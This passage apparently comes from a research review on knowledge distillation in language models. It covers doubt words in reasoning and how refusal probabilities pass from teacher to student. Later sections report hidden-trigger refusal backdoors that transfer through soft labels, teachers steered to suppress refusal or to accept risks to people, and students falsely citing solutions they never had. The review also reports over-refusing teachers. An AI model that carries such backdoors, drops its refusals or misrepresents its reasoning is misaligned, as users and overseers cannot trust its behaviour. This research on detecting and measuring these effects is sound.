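The researchers then finetuned the model on either 800 correct responses written without help or 800 correct responses written from the full solution. With the first set, its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. With the second, it fell to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. However, the responses in the second set were also about one-sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing expressions of doubt from the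 effect of removing other content.

A companion paper by the same lead researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of removing expressed doubt. The models saw no solutions and were told only to proceed without expressing uncertainty. Each model then trained on 800 of its own correct responses. AIME24 accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (24 problems to 13) for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some confounding remains, because the instruction probably also shortened the responses, and problems that a model can solve without reconsidering are likely to be easier than average.

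Other tests changed the use of doubt words more directly. When Kim, Luo and colleagues penalized these words during reinforcement learning, responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. Blocking the words at inference lowered scores by around 10%, even though the models sometimes found other ways to express doubt. In the companion paper, inserting short phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts led about 15% of them to the right answer. Attempts interrupted 90% of the way through almost never recovered if they resumed without such a phrase.

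The doubts that reasoning models express are poorly calibrated. Across four models, when doubt alone prompted a correction, with no visible error, the reasoning had actually gone wrong only 24.4% of the time. These doubts can still be useful as a trigger for checking, because wasting some tokens on a needless check does less harm than missing an error that makes the answer wrong. A student that stops expressing them can therefore become less accurate, whereas losing calibrated percentages doesn't usually reduce a student's accuracy.

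Students also pick up the habit easily from hard labels. The companion paper finetuned several models on 800 written solutions from stronger reasoning models, in which "wait" appeared an average of 77 times per response. Three of the students improved on AIME24, scoring as much as 2.6 times their starting level, while others got worse. The students that improved had assigned words like "wait" a reasonable probability before training.

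### Where fewer hedges came with better accuracy

A model can express less doubt without losing accuracy. SDPO produced higher accuracy than GRPO, with shorter responses and fewer doubt words, on tool use, coding, and questions about chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. But on math, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that SDPO cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME24 score by about 40% when the teacher had the full solution.

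They attribute the difference to how closely the test resembles the training data. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and a tenth of them are held out for testing. The coding set uses the same 131 problems for training and testing. The math models were trained on 14,000 varied problems and tested on benchmarks that include none of them. Expressing doubt helps a model recover from a wrong start on an unfamiliar kind of question, but usually adds little on a familiar one.

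To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 math problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. It did worst on unseen problems when trained on the fewest, as one would expect if the short, confident style works only on familiar kinds of problem. The good results in chemistry and coding don't show how those students would do on new kinds of question.

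### Students that cite a solution they never had

The link between fewer doubt words and lower accuracy is weaker in two later papers that applied a self-distillation method called OPSD to math. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) found in *Teach Yourself Where to Look* that OPSD made Qwen3-4B write 70.9% more doubt words per response, while its average accuracy fell from 46.8% to 42.4%. Its responses also became much longer, but doubt words still increased after the researchers adjusted for length.

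In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found almost no change in the rate of doubt words, but students often justified a step by citing an "example solution" or "provided solution" that wasn't in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | Responses citing a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% → 52.5% | 13.7 → 13.9 | 13.6% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3% → 58.9% | 14.2 → 13.6 | 20.0% → 63.9% |
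| OLMo 7B | 63.9% → 60.6% | 12.6 → 12.4 | 20.6% → 32.2% |

The models' responses contained these phrases fairly often even before training, so the search probably counts some innocent uses, but those can't explain a rise to two-thirds of responses. The teacher had a solution to cite, and the student learned to cite one without having it, much as Zhang and colleagues' students learned to state near-certainty without the evidence for it.

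Chen and colleagues corrected the teacher instead of the student. They found one direction in the model's hidden states associated with citing a solution and another associated with reconsidering a step. While the teacher scored the student's text, they subtracted the first and added the second. Citations fell back to 13.1%, 19.2% and 13.3% of responses, and accuracy was 61.1%, 66.1% and 63.3%, close to where the models had started. Together with the result from Arib and colleagues, this suggests that counting doubt words is a poor way to measure what a student has lost, because a student can keep saying "wait" at the usual rate and still reason as though someone had given it the answer.

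### Soft against hard labels

A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment comparing hedging or stated confidence between students trained on soft labels and students trained on hard labels from the same teacher. In theory, enough fairly sampled text should work about as well as soft labels here too, because a hedge is a sequence of tokens like any other.

Nobody seems to have checked whether hard-label or soft-label students keep more of a teacher's hedges. Wang and colleagues compared benchmark scores, and *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) compared how much training text the students could reproduce. Overall rates were similar, but the hard-label student had memorized 50 passages that its teacher had also memorized and an independently trained model had not, 2.7 times as many as the soft-label student. This hints that hard labels pass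 on more of a teacher's exact wording, which might include its hedges.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case, and it uses the two kinds of label one after the other. It had models tag each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then base the final answer on the reliable steps. The tags came from checking the model's claims against search results. The first stage finetuned the models on tagged text, and the second used on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher's probabilities. A factuality score that rewards both the share and the number of supported claims rose from 60.6 to 63.2 after the first stage and 66.1 after the second for Qwen3-4B, and from 65.6 to 69.1 and then 70.6 for Qwen3-8B.

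The second stage added a stronger teacher and more training along with soft labels, so the further gain can't be credited to the soft labels alone. Luo and colleagues' main results also score the final answers, not the accuracy of the tags. But the design reduces the risk that the student learns the teacher's doubt instead of its own, because the teacher's probability that the next tag is "reliable" concerns a claim the student wrote. A teacher that knows more can judge that claim better, though after training the student still has to predict the tag from its own knowledge.

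## Refusing or complying as a probability

Suppose two teachers get the same borderline request, such as how to open a locked door without a key. One refuses it 45% of the time and the other 5%. Both usually answer, so if the developer records only the more likely outcome, both teachers get the label "answer" and the difference is lost. The teachers' probabilities preserve the difference, and repeated sampling can also reveal it. 20 responses from each teacher would include about nine refusals from the first and one from the second, although detecting much rarer refusals takes far more samples.

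As with hedges, a low sampling temperature can make these refusals rarer in the training text, and filtering can remove them entirely. Always taking the most probable token can make them more common, because refusals tend to start with the same words, while answers start in many ways. If the first teacher starts every refusal with "I" (45%) and splits its answers between "To" (30%) and "You" (25%), the most probable first token is "I", and the developer collects a refusal.

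Real models refuse some requests only some of the time. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled up to 25 responses to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from four open reasoning models and scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For every model, the scores on some prompts had a standard deviation of about 0.5, the highest possible, which means the model refused about half the time and fully complied the other half.

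### Measuring a refusal probability

For a request $x$, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all responses that decline it. The refusal probability is

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{R}} P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Nobody can list every refusing response, so researchers either sample responses and count the refusals or add up the probabilities of some common refusing openings.

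Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated the probability of refusal by adding the probabilities of openings such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the early and middle stages of training, the estimated probability that the model would refuse an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%. The researchers generated responses by always taking the most probable token, which would usually hide a tendency this weak. The estimate is approximate because the list includes "No," which also begins many ordinary answers, and counts some responses twice, since it has both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts the same way.

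A quicker method is to measure the probability of a single refusal phrase. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its response with "I can't", which they report covers about 88% of its refusals. This log-probability separated refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.764, so it is a usable but weak score for ranking prompts.

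This log-probability can't be used as a refusal rate. When the researchers fitted a simple predictor of it, the cutoffs that best separated refusals from answers were between −28 and −25, which correspond to probabilities of about one in a hundred billion or less. They conclude that the log-probability is low even for prompts the model refuses. This is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure, because a model that usually opens its refusals with "I can't" should give those words a substantial probability when it is about to refuse.

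First tokens are even less informative for reasoning models, which can decide while they reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of reasoning per prompt and five final responses from each chain. Fixing the chain made the outcome much more predictable in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the compliance score fell to 0.003. As with factual answers, a token probability read after the reasoning would therefore not show how often the model refuses.

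Counting sampled refusals requires a way to recognize them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a classifier trained to detect unsafe content is unsuitable for harmless requests, because it correctly labels a needless refusal as safe. Refusal probability has no equivalent of ECE, because a 45% refusal rate does not mean that the request is 45% likely to be harmful, and so there is no accuracy to compare it with. A test of distillation therefore has to compare the student's refusal rate with the teacher's.

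### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) made the probability of refusing easy to read. They trained a model on data with a special "refuse" token in front of every refusal and a "respond" token in front of every other response. The trained model generates one of these tokens before anything else, so the probability of the "refuse" token can be used in place of the sum of the probabilities of all refusing responses.

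The developer picks a threshold, and the model refuses whenever the refusal token's probability is above it. With the two teachers from the start of this section, a threshold of 0.5 makes both answer, 0.3 makes only the first refuse, and 0.03 makes both refuse. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining. The researchers also trained a model with five refusal tokens for different reasons, such as safety or an incomplete question, so a developer can adjust each kind of refusal separately.

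A test with Llama 3 8B used 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering the threshold made the model refuse more requests in both groups. When the training data included harmless requests that resembled the refused ones, the token gave a better trade-off between failing to refuse and refusing wrongly than ordinary training did.

Jain and colleagues warn that the probability of the "refuse" token may not be perfectly calibrated, so they measure the refusal rate at many thresholds. The model can also generate the token and then answer anyway, although this should be rare after training.

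Such a teacher's soft label would contain its refusal probability at a single position. A developer who collected the teacher's text with a threshold switched on would lose that probability, because a given request would produce the same decision every time, as with a top-1 label.

### A hidden rule that passed through probabilities but not text

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of soft and hard labels for refusal. They trained teachers to refuse almost any request that contained a hidden trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Students then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 ordinary questions, using either the plain text (hard labels) or the teachers' probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (soft labels). Neither group of students trained on triggered refusals.

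The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the students refused. The researchers tried four triggers, and the first two columns of results use the one that transferred best.

| Student | Text, best trigger | Probabilities, best trigger | Text, all four | Probabilities, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% | 2.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
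| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 85.5% | 2.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.9% | 30.8% |
| Average | 1.1% | 57.5% | 1.3% | 31.0% |

The original models refused 2.2% of triggered prompts on average, so training on the text had no measurable effect. Students trained on the probabilities learned the rule itself and not just a general tendency to refuse, because for the best trigger they refused only 4% to 6% of prompts that lacked it. Even students trained on probabilities over lists of numbers refused 9.9% of triggered prompts across the four triggers, compared with 2.1% for students trained on number lists as text.

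The results were different for benchmark knowledge, where text and probabilities produced the same average gain. The researchers finetuned teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and distilled them in the same ways. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with either method. The teachers had trained on the test questions, but the students never saw them. The test has only 198 questions, so the average gain is about ten more right answers per student.

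Mansurov and colleagues argue that a broad trait such as benchmark knowledge slightly changes what a teacher writes almost everywhere, whereas a hidden rule hardly changes its ordinary text. They don't identify which probabilities the students learned the rule from. Matching a full distribution may make the student's internal workings more like the teacher's, including parts that the training text doesn't use. This effect should be strongest when both start from the same model, and in both families the students that shared the teacher's starting model learned the rule better than the smaller ones did. But this is weak evidence, because the smaller students also had less capacity.

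The gap between the two kinds of label is too large to be noise, although most results come from single training runs. The refusal count depends on an AI judge, which agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses. A stricter count that required the teacher's exact refusal sentence was 0.0% for every student, because the students refused in their own words. Some responses the judge counted as refusals claimed not to understand the question, but the original models seldom refused the same triggered prompts.

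The bigger limitation is that the researchers planted this behavior and kept it out of the text. An ordinary teacher that refuses a borderline request 45% of the time will refuse in about 45% of the responses a developer samples, and the student can learn from those. The experiment therefore shows that probabilities can carry a refusal rule that is absent from the text, but it didn't test whether a student trained only on text would fail to learn a tendency to refuse that the teacher displays openly.

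### Weakened refusal can pass through text

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that a teacher's weakened refusal can pass to a student through harmless text alone. They made two chat models into teachers by altering their hidden states during generation to suppress refusal, and had each answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The students were unaltered copies of the same models, finetuned on these answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each teacher and student complied with.

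| Strength of the alteration | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

The paper summarizes these results as a transfer ratio, the student's increase in compliance divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{unaltered}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

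At the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen and (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student barely changed until its teacher complied with nearly everything, whereas the Qwen student got worse at every step from 0.10 on.

The teachers generated this text by always choosing the most probable token, so the students trained on top-1 labels, without dark knowledge. This fits Mansurov and colleagues' explanation. The alteration was active while the teacher generated every answer, so it could leave traces throughout the text, whereas a hidden trigger leaves few or none.

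It's less clear that the students learned weaker refusal specifically. The researchers didn't test an alteration of the same size in an unrelated direction, so some of the effect might come from training on the output of any disturbed model. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the test were degenerate. At 0.20, only 1% were, so the ratio of 0.25 at that setting is less affected by degenerate outputs.

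Another study, *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), looked for transfer between different model families. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in order to meet a business goal and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that both got right. In later tests, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the risk-accepting teacher chose the safer option 31% of the time, compared with 59% for a student of the risk-avoiding teacher. When the students wrote the answers and the teachers only scored them, the figures were 28% and 36%.

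In one test, the researchers trained the students without the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers' top predictions differed. This cut the gap between the students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for another student, so a small share of the tokens accounted for much of the gap.

However, the two teachers refused harmful requests at about the same rate, and their students showed no consistent difference in refusing them. A model's willingness to risk people's safety can evidently change without a matching change in how often it refuses harmful requests.

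### Harmless training can erode refusal

A student can also lose refusals it had before distillation, even when its teacher's refusals are intact. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on ordinary instructions, using a loss that weighted a larger chat model's probabilities and human-written reference answers equally. They also finetuned each student on the reference answers alone. The table gives the share of harmful requests the students complied with on two benchmarks.

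| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Finetuned | Distilled | HarmBench: before | Finetuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

Distillation made all three students more compliant with harmful requests on both benchmarks. In four of the six comparisons, finetuning without a teacher increased compliance about as much, so soft labels aren't the main cause in those cases. In the other two, Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, distillation increased compliance more than finetuning did. The soft labels didn't protect the students, but half of the training loss came from reference answers, so the experiment can't show what pure soft labels would have done.

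The prompt format strongly affected compliance. These students trained on prompts in the same chat format as users' requests, with markers separating the user's turn from the model's. When the researchers trained without the markers, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only from 16.0% to 19.2%. It reached 51.4% when both models' prompts had the markers, but was 18.3% when only the student's did. These results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the student's format drives the damage.

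A student's refusals can also differ from its teacher's by design. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher from each of four chat models by strengthening the internal signal associated with refusal. The teachers refused almost everything, including a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. The students wrote responses to 100 harmful requests and learned from their teachers' probabilities on that text. The loss covered only 50 tokens related to refusal.

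Of 805 harmless instructions, the teachers refused 96.5% to 100%, while the students refused 1.2% to 4.0%, close to the original models' 1.4% to 2.2%. The researchers wanted to make the students safer without making them refuse ordinary requests. The students never trained on harmless prompts, so their training data contained no direct evidence of how the teachers responded to such prompts.

More surprisingly, some students hardly moved toward the teacher on harmful requests either. One teacher complied with 0.5% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, and the others complied with none. The Qwen2.5-7B student's compliance fell from 19.3% to 7.3%, but the Llama 3.2 3B student's fell only from 19.6% to 18.9%. The researchers trained the Llama students with a learning rate one-tenth as high, which may explain part of the difference. The result shows that a student can train on a teacher's refusal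 probabilities and still refuse much less often than the teacher. It doesn't show what full soft labels would do, because the loss ignored most of the vocabulary.

### Do students refuse the same requests as their teachers?

A search found no experiments that compare a student's refusal rate with its teacher's on individual borderline prompts. Average refusal rates can't show whether the two models agree on each prompt. Suppose a teacher refuses one request 45% of the time and another 5%, and its student does the reverse. Both models average 25%, although the student has learned the wrong boundary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of self-distillation, reports separate refusal rates for 1,539 requests a model should refuse and 1,539 it should answer. This is better than a single average, but a student could still match its teacher's average in each group while differing on individual prompts.

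*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) comes closest to a prompt-by-prompt comparison, although it compares each student with itself before distillation instead of with its teacher. It uses a multiple-choice test of social bias. Many of the questions don't give enough information to pick a person, so the correct answer is "unknown", which Rath treats as a refusal. Students with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters answered each of 12,148 such questions five times.

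Where the original model refused reliably, distilled students kept a few percentage points fewer of its refusals than students finetuned on human-written answers to the same prompts. This difference did not appear in the usual average scores, or was even reversed. One student distilled from Gemma 2 9B chose "unknown" on 59% of the questions, but these had almost no relation to the questions it had declined before training.

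Adding examples of refusals to the training text caused the opposite problem. Those students chose an "unknown" option on up to 95% of science questions, although it was never the correct answer. Without that option, they answered about as accurately as the original model. They had learned to choose the option whenever it appeared, without learning when to be unsure.

Rath also shows that comparing a student with its teacher would require running the teacher repeatedly. Rerunning one untrained model with different random seeds changed 27% of its "unknown" choices to stereotyped answers, which would have been mistaken for an effect of training in a single comparison. Random variation also limits how closely any student can appear to match its teacher. With five samples per question, the highest correlation a student could reach was 0.99 for Gemma 2 2B but only 0.69 for OLMo 2 1B, whose refusals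 were less consistent between runs.
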